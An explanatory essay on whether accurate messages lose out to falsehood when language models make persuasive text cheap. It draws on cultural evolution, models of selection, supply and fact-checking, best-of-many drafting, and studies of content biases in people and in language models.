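# Does truth lose out when persuasive messages can be generated cheaply and at scale?

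## What it means for truth to win or lose a selection contest

Cultural evolution is the study of how ideas and practices become more or less common as people copy some of them and not others. Researchers have applied it to languages, tools and folk tales, and more recently to rumours and online news. This approach treats public discussion as a contest among messages for attention, belief and repetition. Accuracy may help a message succeed, but so may a frightening detail or a famous name. How much accuracy helps has become a practical question because language models now write persuasive text at almost no cost, so anyone with a claim to push can produce thousands of versions and keep the ones that work.

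### Copying as a process of selection

The modern study of cultural evolution took shape in the 1980s, when Boyd and Richerson (1985) applied the methods of population biology to cultural change in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. They and most of their successors think of culture as information that people learn from one another, by teaching or imitation, and that affects what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) gives home cooking as an example. A cook learns many recipes. Most are too fussy or too bland to make more than once or twice, but a few become regulars. Guests eat these dishes and ask how to make them, so after some years the dishes are common in the neighbourhood, although nobody planned it. This process favours the most nutritious dish only if cooks care about nutrition and can judge it.

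A variant is one of several competing versions of a message, claim or practice, such as a true or a false account of the same fire. Its cultural fitness is the average number of new copies that each existing copy produces in a given period. If 100 people know a rumour and together pass it to 150 new people in a day, its fitness is 1.5 per day. Fitness doesn't measure whether the rumour is true or whether believing it benefits anyone.

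Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, defend the notion of cultural fitness against theorists who think it is. Ideas do spread differently from genes. A gene copy has one parent copy, whereas a person may come to believe in God after meeting a dozen believers, no single one of whom is the source. People also reconstruct what they learn. Someone who tastes a cake and then bakes a similar one may be using a recipe they already knew. These difficulties are smaller when counting reposts online than when counting beliefs. As Acerbi (2019) points out in *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation*, sharing a post reproduces it almost exactly and requires little of the sharer beyond the wish to share.

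People do not copy at random, and researchers call the regular departures from random copying biases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science stresses that the word has only its statistical meaning here, with no suggestion of error or prejudice. Three of them matter most for this subject:

- Content bias is a tendency to attend to, remember or pass on a variant because of what it says.
- Prestige bias is a tendency to copy people who are respected or widely followed.
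- Conformity bias is a tendency to adopt the common variant more often than its share of the population would predict. If 70 of 100 neighbours hold a view, a newcomer who copies one neighbour at random will adopt it 70% of the time. A conformist will adopt it more often than that.

*Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) distinguishes three phases in which a bias can act: choosing to receive a message, storing and recalling it, and choosing to pass it on. A message that succeeds in one phase may fail in the next. For example, an unpleasant picture may catch the eye quickly and then make people look away. Reposting skips the memory phase, which presumably removes one disadvantage of long and complicated claims, including true ones.

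### The marketplace of ideas

There is an old argument that open contest favours truth. Its usual name, the marketplace of ideas, covers at least three different claims.

In *Areopagitica* (1644), Milton urged the English Parliament to stop requiring a licence for printing. Let truth and falsehood grapple, he wrote: "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" But he also wrote that prejudice and custom make truth look less plausible at first than many errors. And he wanted the authorities to be able to trace those responsible for a book after it was published. He commended an earlier order under which no book could appear unless the printer's name, and preferably the author's too, was on a register. For books that proved "mischievous and libellous", he recommended the fire and the executioner.

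John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, and that the hundredth is only comparatively better. He relies instead on people's ability to correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, provided someone keeps putting the facts and arguments in front of them. He calls the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood" and lists heresies that persecutors successfully put down. He adds that people are often as zealous for error as for truth. Truth's advantage, in his view, is that even if persecutors extinguish a true opinion several times, other people will rediscover it over the ages, until it reappears at a favourable moment.

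The market metaphor comes from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1919 dissent in *Abrams v. United States*, which says the best test of truth is a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market". The US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of defendants sentenced to twenty years in prison under the Sedition Act of 1918, a wartime law that, according to the National Constitution Center, punished a wide range of dissenting speech. Holmes called the constitutional theory behind his view an experiment, and he left room for suppressing speech that threatened immediate and serious harm.

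Milton claims that truth wins a fair fight, Mill that error is correctable in the long run, and Holmes that competition is the best test available. Mill's claim translates most easily into evolutionary terms. A true idea does not depend entirely on being copied, because people who investigate the same world will keep rediscovering it. Students of cultural evolution have noticed that when a common engineering problem has only a few effective solutions, people repeatedly arrive at them without copying one another. But an appealing falsehood can also recur if it suits habits of thought that many people share. Rediscovery therefore favours truth only where reality shapes what people come up with more strongly than those habits do.

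Holmes's version has a different problem. If acceptance is the test of truth, truth can hardly lose, because whichever claim wins counts as true. Testing whether accurate claims are at a disadvantage requires a way to establish accuracy other than popularity, such as a measurement or a court record.

### Appeal and vigilance

Acerbi starts instead with an obvious advantage of misinformation, which is that reality constrains it less than it constrains correct information. People who make misinformation can shape a story to be more attention-grabbing and memorable than real events allow. They need not do so knowingly, since websites that publish dull inventions get few visitors and tend to disappear, while those that happen on something attractive remain. Acerbi concludes that some misinformation is "high-quality information", where quality means fit with human psychology rather than truth,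 and that it spreads because online communication works well.

The reasoning is easy to state exactly. Let *a(m)* be the appeal of a message *m* to some audience. A writer who may say anything chooses from a larger set of messages than a writer who may say only accurate things, and the larger set contains the whole of the smaller one. Therefore

max *a(m)* over all messages ≥ max *a(m)* over accurate messages.

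The sign is "greater than or equal to", so it matters how often the two sides are equal. They are equal whenever the most appealing possible claim is true. The gap between them also narrows if audiences penalise claims that look false, because appeal here has to include the audience's doubts. Acerbi suspects that false stories have to stay fairly credible to succeed. His study of articles from misinformation sites illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, because, as he acknowledges, it had no comparison group of accurate news.

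Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic vigilance* (2010) that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms to guard against falsehood. People depend heavily on what others tell them, which exposes them to mistakes and lies. Without some defence, communication would stop being worth the risk. Listeners assess a message by comparing it with what they already believe and considering whether good arguments support it. They also assess its source, considering whether the speaker is likely to know, means them well, and could be held to account for being wrong.

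Sperber (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, goes further and attributes much of speakers' honesty to this wariness. People gain less from lying when listeners are likely to catch them, so vigilance reduces how many lies people tell as well as how many they believe. Sperber was replying to the philosopher Kourken Michaelian, who had questioned the theory's basic tenets. The size of the effect is not settled. Wary listeners can also reject true reports if they check them against mistaken beliefs, which is roughly Milton's point about custom.

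Acerbi accepts the wary-learner view. In *Digital media and cultural evolution* (2026), he writes that people are "not overly gullible" and that journalists and researchers have overstated the threat from online misinformation. He now puts more weight on the people who post, whose success depends partly on how well their content helps them signal an identity or build a coalition within a particular online community. For *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (2023), Altay and Acerbi surveyed about 300 people in Britain and about 300 in the United States. The best predictor of seeing misinformation as dangerous was the belief that other people, particularly distant strangers, are easier to fool than oneself. This is a reason to distrust the intuition that the public will believe anything, but it does not show that the danger is small, because people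 can be worried for a poor reason and still be right.

Appeal and vigilance conflict less than they seem to, because a story can be attractive enough that many people open and share it, yet convince few of them.

### Four measures of losing

People arguing about whether truth is losing often conflate four quantities. Falsehood's share of supply is the proportion of newly produced messages that are false, not counting copies. Spread per message is the average number of copies made of each message. Exposure is how often people see false messages compared with accurate ones. Belief or action is what people think or do after seeing them.

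These measures can give different results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city changes how it treats its drinking water. In the following week, officials and newspapers publish 100 accurate messages about the change, each with 5,000 views. Someone with a text generator publishes 900 false ones from small accounts, each with 20 views. The accurate messages average one repost each and the false ones two. Most readers of the accurate messages already knew the information, so only one view in a thousand changes a reader's mind, compared with one in ten for the false messages.

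| Measure | Accurate | False | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply (messages published) | 100 | 900 | False |
| Spread (reposts per message) | 1 | 2 | False |
| Exposure (total views) | 500,000 | 18,000 | Accurate |
| Belief (views that change a mind) | 500 | 1,800 | False |

In this example, 90% of the messages are false, but they get only about 3.5% of the views, so a researcher who counted messages would find a much larger share of falsehood than one who counted views. Neither figure measures how many people changed their beliefs, which depends here on the one-in-ten rate at which false messages persuade. If that rate were one in a hundred, the false messages would change 180 minds, far fewer than the accurate ones.

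The accurate messages' lead in exposure might not last, either. If each repost drew as many views as an original and produced reposts at the same rate, the false copies would double every round while the accurate ones held steady. By the fifth round, the new false copies would draw 576,000 views, compared with 500,000 for the accurate ones. Whether real chains of reposts run that long is an empirical question.

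How widely a message spreads is a poor measure of how many people believe it. In *The Psychology of Fake News*, a review of research on why people believe and share false news, Pennycook and Rand find a substantial disconnect between belief and sharing. They attribute it largely to inattention, since people often share without stopping to consider accuracy. Repost counts include these shares, as well as satire shared by people who know it is satire.

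Cheap text generation most directly affects supply. Its effect on the other three quantities depends on how platforms distribute messages and how readers respond.

### What "structurally disadvantaged" would have to mean

A disadvantage is structural if it follows from the way people make, select and pass on messages, and if it persists when both sides have the same tools. Suppose a group uses a language model to write hundreds of posts a day spreading a false rumour about a hospital, while the hospital answers with a weekly press release. The rumour may well win, but perhaps only because the hospital responds slowly, and its advantage might disappear if the hospital used a model too.

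Even if both sides have the same model, budget and access to readers, the people spreading the rumour have more messages to choose from. The hospital also has to find out what happened before it can say so, and interviewing staff and reading records takes time even if the writing takes none. Both disadvantages come from the requirement to be accurate. That requirement does not include a sober tone, though the hospital may prefer one. An honest writer can use a frightening detail as freely as anyone if it is true, so a loss caused by dull writing would not count as truth losing the contest.

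Other differences, just as structural, favour the hospital. Outsiders can inspect its records, and readers know it has a reputation to lose. Witnesses who have never met also tend to agree about what happened, while people making up accounts separately tend not to. Truth is therefore structurally disadvantaged only if the earlier differences outweigh these, on a stated measure and over a stated period. The period matters because Mill was thinking in centuries, and a truth that wins over that span is little help to a patient choosing a hospital this week.

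Whether truth's disadvantage persists also depends on what readers learn. If the rumour works for a month, until people stop trusting the accounts behind it, it does real harm but puts truth at only a temporary disadvantage. If people instead come to distrust everything they read about the hospital, including accurate statements, truth could suffer a lasting loss, as measured by belief, even though the rumour no longer convinces anyone.

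## A simple model of selection, supply and checking

Whether the burdens of accuracy outweigh its advantages depends partly on how large each effect is. A small advantage in how often a message is copied compounds over time, and a large influx of new messages can outweigh the sorting readers have already done. A model with a few numbers can show each effect separately and illustrate how they interact. It doesn't measure any real platform, and its values are invented except where a source supplies them.

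### Selection

In this model, every message on a platform about some topic is either true or false, and *x* is the false share of the messages in circulation. People copy messages in rounds, and in each round a false message gets *a* copies for every copy that a true one gets. So *a* is the cultural fitness of false messages divided by that of true ones. It is above 1 if false messages spread better and below 1 if true ones do.

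The mix is easiest to follow through the odds, meaning the number of false messages per true one, or *x*/(1 − *x*). With 20 false messages and 80 true ones, the odds are 0.25. Each round multiplies them by the same factor:

new odds = *a* × old odds

After *t* rounds, the odds have been multiplied by *a* to the power *t*. If false messages have a 10% advantage (*a* = 1.1), the odds grow about 2.6-fold in ten rounds.

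How much the false share grows depends on where it starts. Ten rounds at *a* = 1.1 take it from 1% to 2.6%, from 50% to 72%, or from 99% to 99.6%. Plotted over time, the share follows an S-shaped curve. *Model 3*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, produces the same shape from a slightly different rule. Each person meets another at random and, if that person has the favoured variant, adopts it with probability *s*. The favoured variant's share *p* then grows by *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) in each round, which is largest when half the population has each variant. In the odds model, a falsehood with a 10% advantage needs 48 rounds to get from 1% of messages to half of them, and an observer would see little change for most of that time.

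Only the ratio matters, so if a platform grows and every message gets twice as many copies, the odds don't change. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, makes the corresponding point about microbes, that the ratio of two types' growth per generation governs how their mix changes. He adds that many experiments instead report a ratio of continuous growth rates, which doesn't predict the speed of change. A value for *a* likewise needs a stated round length, because a 10% advantage per hour multiplies the odds by about ten in a day, while a 10% advantage per week takes more than five months to do the same.

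### Detection

Now suppose that moderators, fact-checkers or wary readers catch a share *d* of false messages before anyone passes them on. The odds then change by a factor of *a*(1 − *d*) in each round, and falsehood stops gaining when that factor falls to 1. The break-even detection rate is therefore

*d* = 1 − 1/*a*

Checkers would have to catch only 9% of false messages if *a* = 1.1, and 41% if *a* = 1.7, the value suggested by the widely quoted figure of 70% more retweets for false news. If false messages got ten times as many copies as true ones, checkers would have to catch 90% of them.

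If checkers also wrongly stop a share *e* of true messages, the break-even rate rises to 1 − (1 − *e*)/*a*. With *a* = 1.7 and *e* = 10%, they have to catch 47% of false messages to break even. At that rate the false share stops growing but doesn't shrink, so a topic on which 60% of messages are false stays at 60%.

Merlino and Tabasso (2022), in *Optimal Verification of (Mis)Information in Networks*, study a richer model in which a true and a false message spread through the same population and some people verify whatever reaches them. If enough people verify, the false message dies out. But people who check the false message learn the truth and spread it, so letting some falsehood circulate can increase the number of people who know the truth. This result depends on enough people ignoring unverified messages that go against their leanings. In the odds equation, a caught falsehood disappears,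 so the equation understates the value of checking when debunking a rumour draws attention to the facts.

### Supply

So far every message has been a copy of an earlier one. Let *m* be the share of circulating messages that are new in each round, and *q* the false share among those new messages. The rest are copies, and people choose them as before. The false share in the next round is then

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *ax* / (*ax* + 1 − *x*) + *mq*

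The fraction is the odds equation rewritten as a share, where *a* is the net ratio after any checking. A value of 0.8 could mean either that false messages are a little duller than true ones, or that they have an advantage of 1.7 but checkers catch 53% of them.

Take *a* = 0.8, so that copying favours truth. Without new messages, falsehood would dwindle towards zero. With a steady inflow, the false share settles at the level where copying removes as much falsehood in each round as the inflow adds. Setting *x*′ equal to *x* gives that level. For *m* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.5 the equation becomes 0.2*x*² − 0.38*x* + 0.1 = 0, and its only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.32. The same calculation for larger and less accurate inflows gives these long-run false shares:

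| | Half of new messages false (*q* = 0.5) | Nine in ten false (*q* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of messages new (*m* = 0.2) | 32% | 71% |
| Four fifths new (*m* = 0.8) | 49% | 89% |

People prefer true messages to the same degree in all four cells. A large supply of new messages overwhelms that preference because selection takes time to work. When a fifth of messages are new in each round, the average message in circulation has been through about four rounds of copying. When four fifths are new, the average is about a quarter of a round, and most of the messages people see have not yet been through selection.

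The table also shows the effects of volume and accuracy separately. Raising *m* alone takes the false share from 32% to 49%, while raising *q* alone takes it to 71%. As long as copying favours truth, the false share settles below *q* at any volume. Under these assumptions, a large supply of cheaply generated messages from mostly accurate writers would not make the platform mostly false, though it would still weaken the sorting that readers do.

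Biologists call this effect migration swamping. *Evolution of polygenic traits under global vs local adaptation* (Yeaman, 2022) describes the standard case, in which an island population is adapting to local conditions while migrants keep bringing in a less suitable gene variant. The island loses the better variant if the migration rate exceeds the strength of selection for it. The supply equation has the same threshold when every new message is false, and true messages vanish once *m* reaches 1 − *a*, which is 20% in this example. Below the threshold, the false share settles at *m*/(1 − *a*), so an inflow of 10% is enough to make half of all messages false.

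Davinack (2026), in *Migration Thresholds Govern Allele Collapse Under Repeated Gene Flooding*, simulated a proposal to control invasive animals by releasing inbred ones into the population generation after generation. The resident gene variants usually survived when migrants made up less than about 10–15% of breeders, and almost always disappeared above roughly 15–20%. This shift is more abrupt than the one the supply equation produces. Real inflows of messages include some true ones, so truth would become less common without disappearing.

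If we want to measure exposure, *x* and *m* have to count views instead of posts, so writing ten thousand posts raises *m* only if people see them.

The supply equation takes people's preference for truth as given. McAdams (2026), in *The Economic Epidemiology of Ideas*, derives it from their behaviour. In his model, people get a noisy private hint about whether each idea is true, keep only the ideas that seem likely enough to be true, and pass those on to others, who filter them again. In his worked example, only 20% of new ideas are true. Of the ideas people keep after hearing them directly from producers, 48% are true, and repeated filtering raises the true share of everything people know to about 74%. If producers create more ideas, fewer people filter each one and the true share falls, even though new ideas are no less accurate.

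McAdams also lets producers respond to costs. In one version of the example, cutting production costs by a fifth lowers the true share from 67% to 50%, because other people's ideas become so unreliable that everyone almost completely ignores them. In another version, the cost of attention rises steadily as more of it is used, instead of staying fixed up to a limit, and the same cut lowers the true share only from 65.5% to 63.5%. Lower production costs reduce accuracy in both versions, but the size of the drop depends on an assumption about the cost of attention that nobody has measured for a real platform.

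### Choosing the best of many drafts

Writers can generate many drafts, predict or test how people will respond, and publish only the best. How much an untruthful writer gains from having a wider choice depends on how appeal varies from draft to draft.

Suppose each draft's appeal is a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft scoring 1 is then more appealing than about 84% of drafts. The expected score of the best of *n* drafts is

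*E*ₙ = *n* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*z*

where φ is the height of the bell curve at *z* and Φ is the proportion of drafts scoring below *z*. The integral runs over every possible winning score and weights each by the chance that one draft gets it while the other *n* − 1 score lower. There is no simple exact formula for the answer, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it for up to 200 draws. The expected best score is 0 for one draft, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred, 3.24 for a thousand and 3.85 for ten thousand.

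The returns from extra drafts diminish quickly. The expected maximum of ten thousand draws is 3.85. For a million draws it is 4.86, according to DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014) in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, so a hundred times as many drafts adds only about one unit. They advise against the popular approximation √(2 ln *n*), which gives 4.29 for ten thousand draws.

Diminishing returns can help a truthful writer. Suppose exactly a tenth of all drafts are true and appeal is unrelated to truth. With ten drafts, the truthful writer has one to use, and the handicap against a writer who can use all ten is 1.54. With a thousand drafts, the truthful writer can choose from a hundred, and the handicap falls to 3.24 − 2.51 = 0.73. Generating more drafts reduces the handicap here because extra drafts add more appeal for the writer who has fewer usable ones.

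The gap widens if false drafts vary more in appeal than true ones. This is plausible because false drafts are less constrained by reality, so they can be more ridiculous as well as more thrilling. Suppose one writer has *n* usable true drafts and the other has *n* usable false ones, with the same average appeal but a standard deviation of 1 for the true drafts and 1.5 for the false ones. The best false draft then scores 1.5 × *E*ₙ, and the handicap is half of *E*ₙ.

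The handicap can also grow if generating drafts gets easier while checking them remains laborious. Suppose the truthful writer can establish the truth of only ten drafts, however many the other writer generates. The handicap is then *E*ₙ − 1.54.

| Drafts generated | A tenth of drafts true | False drafts vary more | Truthful writer stuck at ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
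| 1,000 | 0.73 | 1.62 | 1.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

The handicap grows most when checking is the bottleneck, from zero to 2.31 standard deviations, but this ranking depends on setting the standard deviation of false drafts to 1.5. If it were 2, greater variety would add just as much to the handicap over the same range, from a higher starting point.

Suppose each unit of appeal brings 10% more copies. At ten thousand drafts, a handicap of 0.61 then gives *a* = 1.06, and checkers could cancel it by catching about 6% of false messages. A handicap of 2.31 gives *a* = 1.25, and checkers would need to catch 20% to cancel it.

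A writer also has to know which draft is best. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), on AI agents that choose among candidate solutions, compares judges of different accuracy. A judge that picks the better of two candidates 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to do as well as a judge with 79.4% accuracy does with eight. If the same holds for messages, good data on how audiences respond may help a writer as much as having over a hundred times as many drafts. Both writers can use such data, but a writer who can't tell which drafts will work gains little from having many.

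Real scores also may not follow a bell curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined the scores of 8,192 AI responses to each of several prompts and found systematic departures from the curve, particularly at the extremes. If very appealing drafts are more common than the curve implies, extra drafts help more than the table shows. If appeal has a ceiling, the bottleneck handicap eventually stops growing.

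### The cost of checking

*VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of false articles written by language models, illustrates the gap between the two costs. Generating an article with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.38 US cents on average, and having an AI agent fact-check it cost 17.89 cents, 13 times as much. For the cheapest models, generating an article cost about 0.1 cents and checking it cost more than 20 cents, a ratio of over 100. Web searches accounted for about two thirds of the checking cost.

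Suppose two writers have $10 each, and the truthful one checks every draft while the other checks none. At Sonnet 4.5's prices, the truthful writer gets about 50 drafts and the other gets about 720, which gives the truthful writer a handicap of roughly 0.9 even if every checked draft is true. With the cheapest generators, the truthful writer gets fewer than 50 drafts and the other gets ten thousand, and the handicap is at least 1.6. Cheaper generation widens the gap as long as checking costs stay the same. If both costs fell in proportion, the gap would narrow, for the same reason as when a fixed tenth of drafts are true.

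*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that checking will not get easier at the same rate as generating. A better generator lets one person produce many more plausible items, but checkers have to examine items individually, and complex claims are hard to check in parallel. This argument is convincing for scientific papers, because each paper makes its own claims. It applies less well to persuasion, because a hospital that has established what happened can put the same facts into a thousand drafts. It then only has to check that the drafts stick to those facts, which is presumably less work than investigating each one from scratch.

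A truthful writer can also rank the drafts by appeal before checking them. If a tenth of ten thousand drafts are true, working down the list until one passes takes ten checks on average, which cost about $2 at 20 cents each. The writer ends up with the most appealing true draft, and the handicap is 0.61. Checking ten drafts at random would usually find only about one true draft, so the writer would have little choice over how appealing it was.

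That saving depends on appealing drafts being true as often as dull ones. If only one in a hundred of the top drafts is true, the writer should expect to check about a hundred to find a true one. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI systems, argues that checking capacity is the main limit on output when every candidate needs checking and checking takes far more resources than generation. When a system filters candidates first, the best way to divide a budget depends on how the chance of being valid changes with rank. Checking is therefore likely to limit output most for breaking news, where nobody has established the facts yet and the most gripping versions may well be wrong.

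### What decides the outcome

In this model the outcome depends on the relative appeal of false messages, the amount and accuracy of new supply, the detection rate, and the cost of checking relative to generating. Cheap generation matters only through its effect on these quantities. It can raise the amount of new supply, *m*, and it can raise the false share of that supply, *q*, if the people who use it most are careless or dishonest. It also lets writers choose from more drafts. Detection is the main counterweight, but catching just enough false messages to cancel their advantage only brings the false share in circulation to *q*. If 90% of new messages are false, checkers have to catch many more than that, or stop false messages before they enter circulation. Even stopping half of them before they enter would leave 82% of the remaining new messages false.

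The model leaves out platforms' control over who sees what. A ranking system that promotes whatever people already share would amplify the more appealing side's advantage, while one that holds back posts from new accounts would lower *m*. The model also treats *a* as fixed, although audiences may become more or less selective as the mix changes, as they do in *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026).

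Finally, every message in the model is either true or false, while many real messages are partly true. A writer who generates a thousand accurate drafts and publishes the most persuasive may choose the one that leaves out the most inconvenient facts, and this would count in the model as a win for truth.

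## Content biases: what makes a message attractive whether or not it is true

In the odds model, false messages become more common relative to true ones only if people copy them more readily. People might do so because false messages contain more of what they like to read and repeat. Researchers in cultural evolution have identified several such features, mostly with a laboratory version of the telephone game.

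### What survives retelling

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the transmission chain to study how memories change as people reproduce them. One participant reads a short text and writes down what they remember, then the next participant reads that version and does the same. The researchers first divide the original into small pieces of information, so they can count how many pieces of each kind remain after each step. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) explains that the texts that emerge after repeated retelling carry information about the biases of the individual learners.

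Stubbersfield reviews this research, and Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, describe several of the original texts. Five biases come up most often:

- Negative content. Bebbington and colleagues (2017) used a story about a girl flying to Australia, who sits near a man with a nasty cold but also gets moved to business class. Bad events survived better than good ones. Participants also tended to resolve ambiguous events for the worse, so a man who takes an old woman's bag was more likely to become a thief than a helper.
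- Threats. Blaine and Boyer (2018) asked people which statements about a product they would pass on. A warning that a running shoe's strap could cause sprained ankles did better than a complaint that its fabric might smell. Danger seems to matter more than unpleasantness in general.
- Social information. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) found that people passed on a student's affair with her professor more fully and accurately than the same student's oversleeping and missing a lecture.
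- Disgust. Eriksson and Coultas (2014) found that people were more likely to choose, remember and share the more disgusting versions of urban legends. In a later study, Americans again preferred to share disgusting stories, but Indian participants preferred happy or surprising ones.
- Mildly counterintuitive content, which breaks a few basic expectations about how things work. A ghost walks through walls but gets jealous like anyone else. Norenzayan and colleagues (2006) found that the successful Grimm tales tend to have two or three such elements, while the unsuccessful ones show no such pattern.

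The usual explanation for the first two biases is that ignoring a real danger does more harm than heeding a false alarm. The same reasoning may explain why negative wording makes a claim more believable. Fessler and colleagues (2014) found that people judged a statement that 60% of plaintiffs lose at trial to be more truthful than the equivalent statement that 40% win.

### Attention, memory and sharing

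Stubbersfield concludes that threats and negative content have their clearest advantage in attention and memory, and that the evidence on sharing is mixed. What people share depends heavily on the audience. In one experiment, people preferred to pass positive stories to strangers and chose negative ones only for friends. In another, the preference for negative content disappeared when the listener was present. People want to make a good impression, and sharing bad news can make them look bad.

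Stereotypical details survive better than surprising ones when a message is passed along a chain of people, even though individuals often remember the surprising details slightly better. Lyons and Kashima (2006) found this advantage for stereotypical details only when participants were communicating with someone else, presumably because familiar details are easier to get across.

People can repost a message without remembering it, so biases in what people remember should matter less online. Acerbi (2022) compared retelling a story with choosing to share it, and found that the biases towards negative, disgusting and threatening content were weaker for sharing, although negative content still did better than neutral content. Retelling experiments may therefore overstate how much a frightening detail helps a message spread on social media.

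### What hoax sites publish

For his 2019 study, Acerbi took 26 websites from Snopes and BuzzFeed lists of known hoax publishers. In August and September 2018 he collected the ten most prominent articles on each home page, 260 in all, and coded each by hand for seven features. Four other people each coded 50 of the articles independently and agreed with him on 87% of judgements.

He rated 49% of the articles as negative overall, 42% as neutral and only 9% as positive. At least one of the seven features appeared in 86% of them:

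| Feature | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Gossip, cheating, alliances and other salient social interactions | 50% |
| Celebrities, including politicians | 48% |
| Threats | 28% |
| Sexual content | 17% |
| Disgust | 15% |
| Mildly counterintuitive content | 13% |

The seventh feature, found in 8% of articles, was a particular kind of counterintuitive content, such as organ transplants between species. Political articles made up 40% of the sample and relied mostly on famous people and their dealings with one another. Only 19% of political articles had any of the other features, compared with 57% of non-political articles.

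These figures describe what the sites chose to promote. They don't show that articles with more of these features spread further, and without a matching sample of accurate news, they can't show that these features are more common in hoaxes. Half of ordinary news might also involve salient social interactions, and Acerbi expects them to be prominent there.

### Negative and moral words in the field

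Headline tests come closer to showing the effect of a feature. Upworthy, an American website that pioneered click-bait, routinely showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same story and compared the clicks. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines per story, an early, manual version of choosing the best of many drafts. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines and more than 205 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

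The competing headlines all led to the same story, so differences between true and false stories cannot explain the result. But the effect is small. A 2.3% increase raises the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks per ten thousand views. Clicking is also only a first step towards sharing, although *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports a similar preference in the news articles people share.

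The evidence on moral outrage is more disputed. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "kill", "protest" and "compassion". Each additional word of this kind was associated with about 20% more retweets. One explanation is that moral language signals which group the writer belongs to, while emotion gives people a motive to share.

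Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced that result with the original data and then applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Before they controlled for other influences, moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two of the six. They also tested an absurd rival theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The letters predicted more retweets in four of the six collections, and a count of the letters outperformed a count of moral-emotional words in five of the six. Such results can appear even though the letters don't cause retweets, because large collections of tweets contain many accidental correlations and researchers have wide latitude in choosing which outliers to drop and which other influences to control for.

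Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, replied with a replication whose analysis was preregistered. In 849,266 messages, each moral-emotional word was associated with 15% more sharing. Their pooled estimate from 27 studies was 12%, with a margin of error from 6% to 19%. This is good evidence that the correlation is real on average, and somewhat smaller than the original estimate. It doesn't settle Burton and colleagues' objection about causes, since people who write heatedly may differ in other ways from people who don't. Experiments by Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, do support a causal effect on what people say they would share. In these experiments, partisans who shared such messages looked more committed to their own side, but the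 other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to.

Bak and Weed (2025), in *Sharing, commenting, and reacting to Danish misinformation*, coded 356 Facebook posts that a Danish fact-checker had rated partly or entirely false, and tested how several features together related to the number of shares, comments and reactions. Negative posts got about 3.0 times as much engagement as otherwise similar neutral posts, and positive posts about 3.4 times. Posts about relations between groups, such as citizens and politicians, got 2.7 times as much as posts without that theme. Images multiplied engagement by about 8 and videos by about 22, though these estimates are imprecise because there were so few posts.

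Threats were among the most common features in the sample, but posts with threats got less engagement than posts without them, and social information made little difference. A feature can therefore be common in misinformation without helping it spread. Bak and Weed suggest that the biases toward threats and social information work mainly through memory, which fits Acerbi's comparison of retelling and sharing. Readers may also have grown tired of threats during the pandemic. Together, the measured features explained about 6% of the variation in engagement. Much of the rest may depend on who posted the false claim or how Facebook ranked it.

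### Language models in the chain

People now use language models to summarise and rewrite messages, so the models' own tendencies can affect which details survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT the materials from five human experiments. They asked it to shorten each text, gave it back its own summary, and repeated this for three steps. In all five cases ChatGPT favoured the same kind of content as people had:

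| Content it favoured | Compared with | Extra share retained (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Other negative and neutral statements | 52 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive details | Other details | 8 |
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that contradict them | 6 |

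Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the pattern in ChatGPT's summaries to its training text, which people had already filtered through their own preferences. The model itself has no evolved fear of injury. A single summary produced most of the loss. They ran only five chains per experiment, with one prompt and one model, and warned that the results might not apply to later models.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, found a different tendency in a longer study with a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They passed each text through 100 chains of 100 steps, asking the model at each step to share the important parts with the next AI agent. One set of texts announced the same career change in different emotional tones, and an AI judge rated the tone along the way. The rating for the most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale. Of the chains that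 began with disgust as the main emotion, only 4% kept it, and most ended up sounding hopeful.

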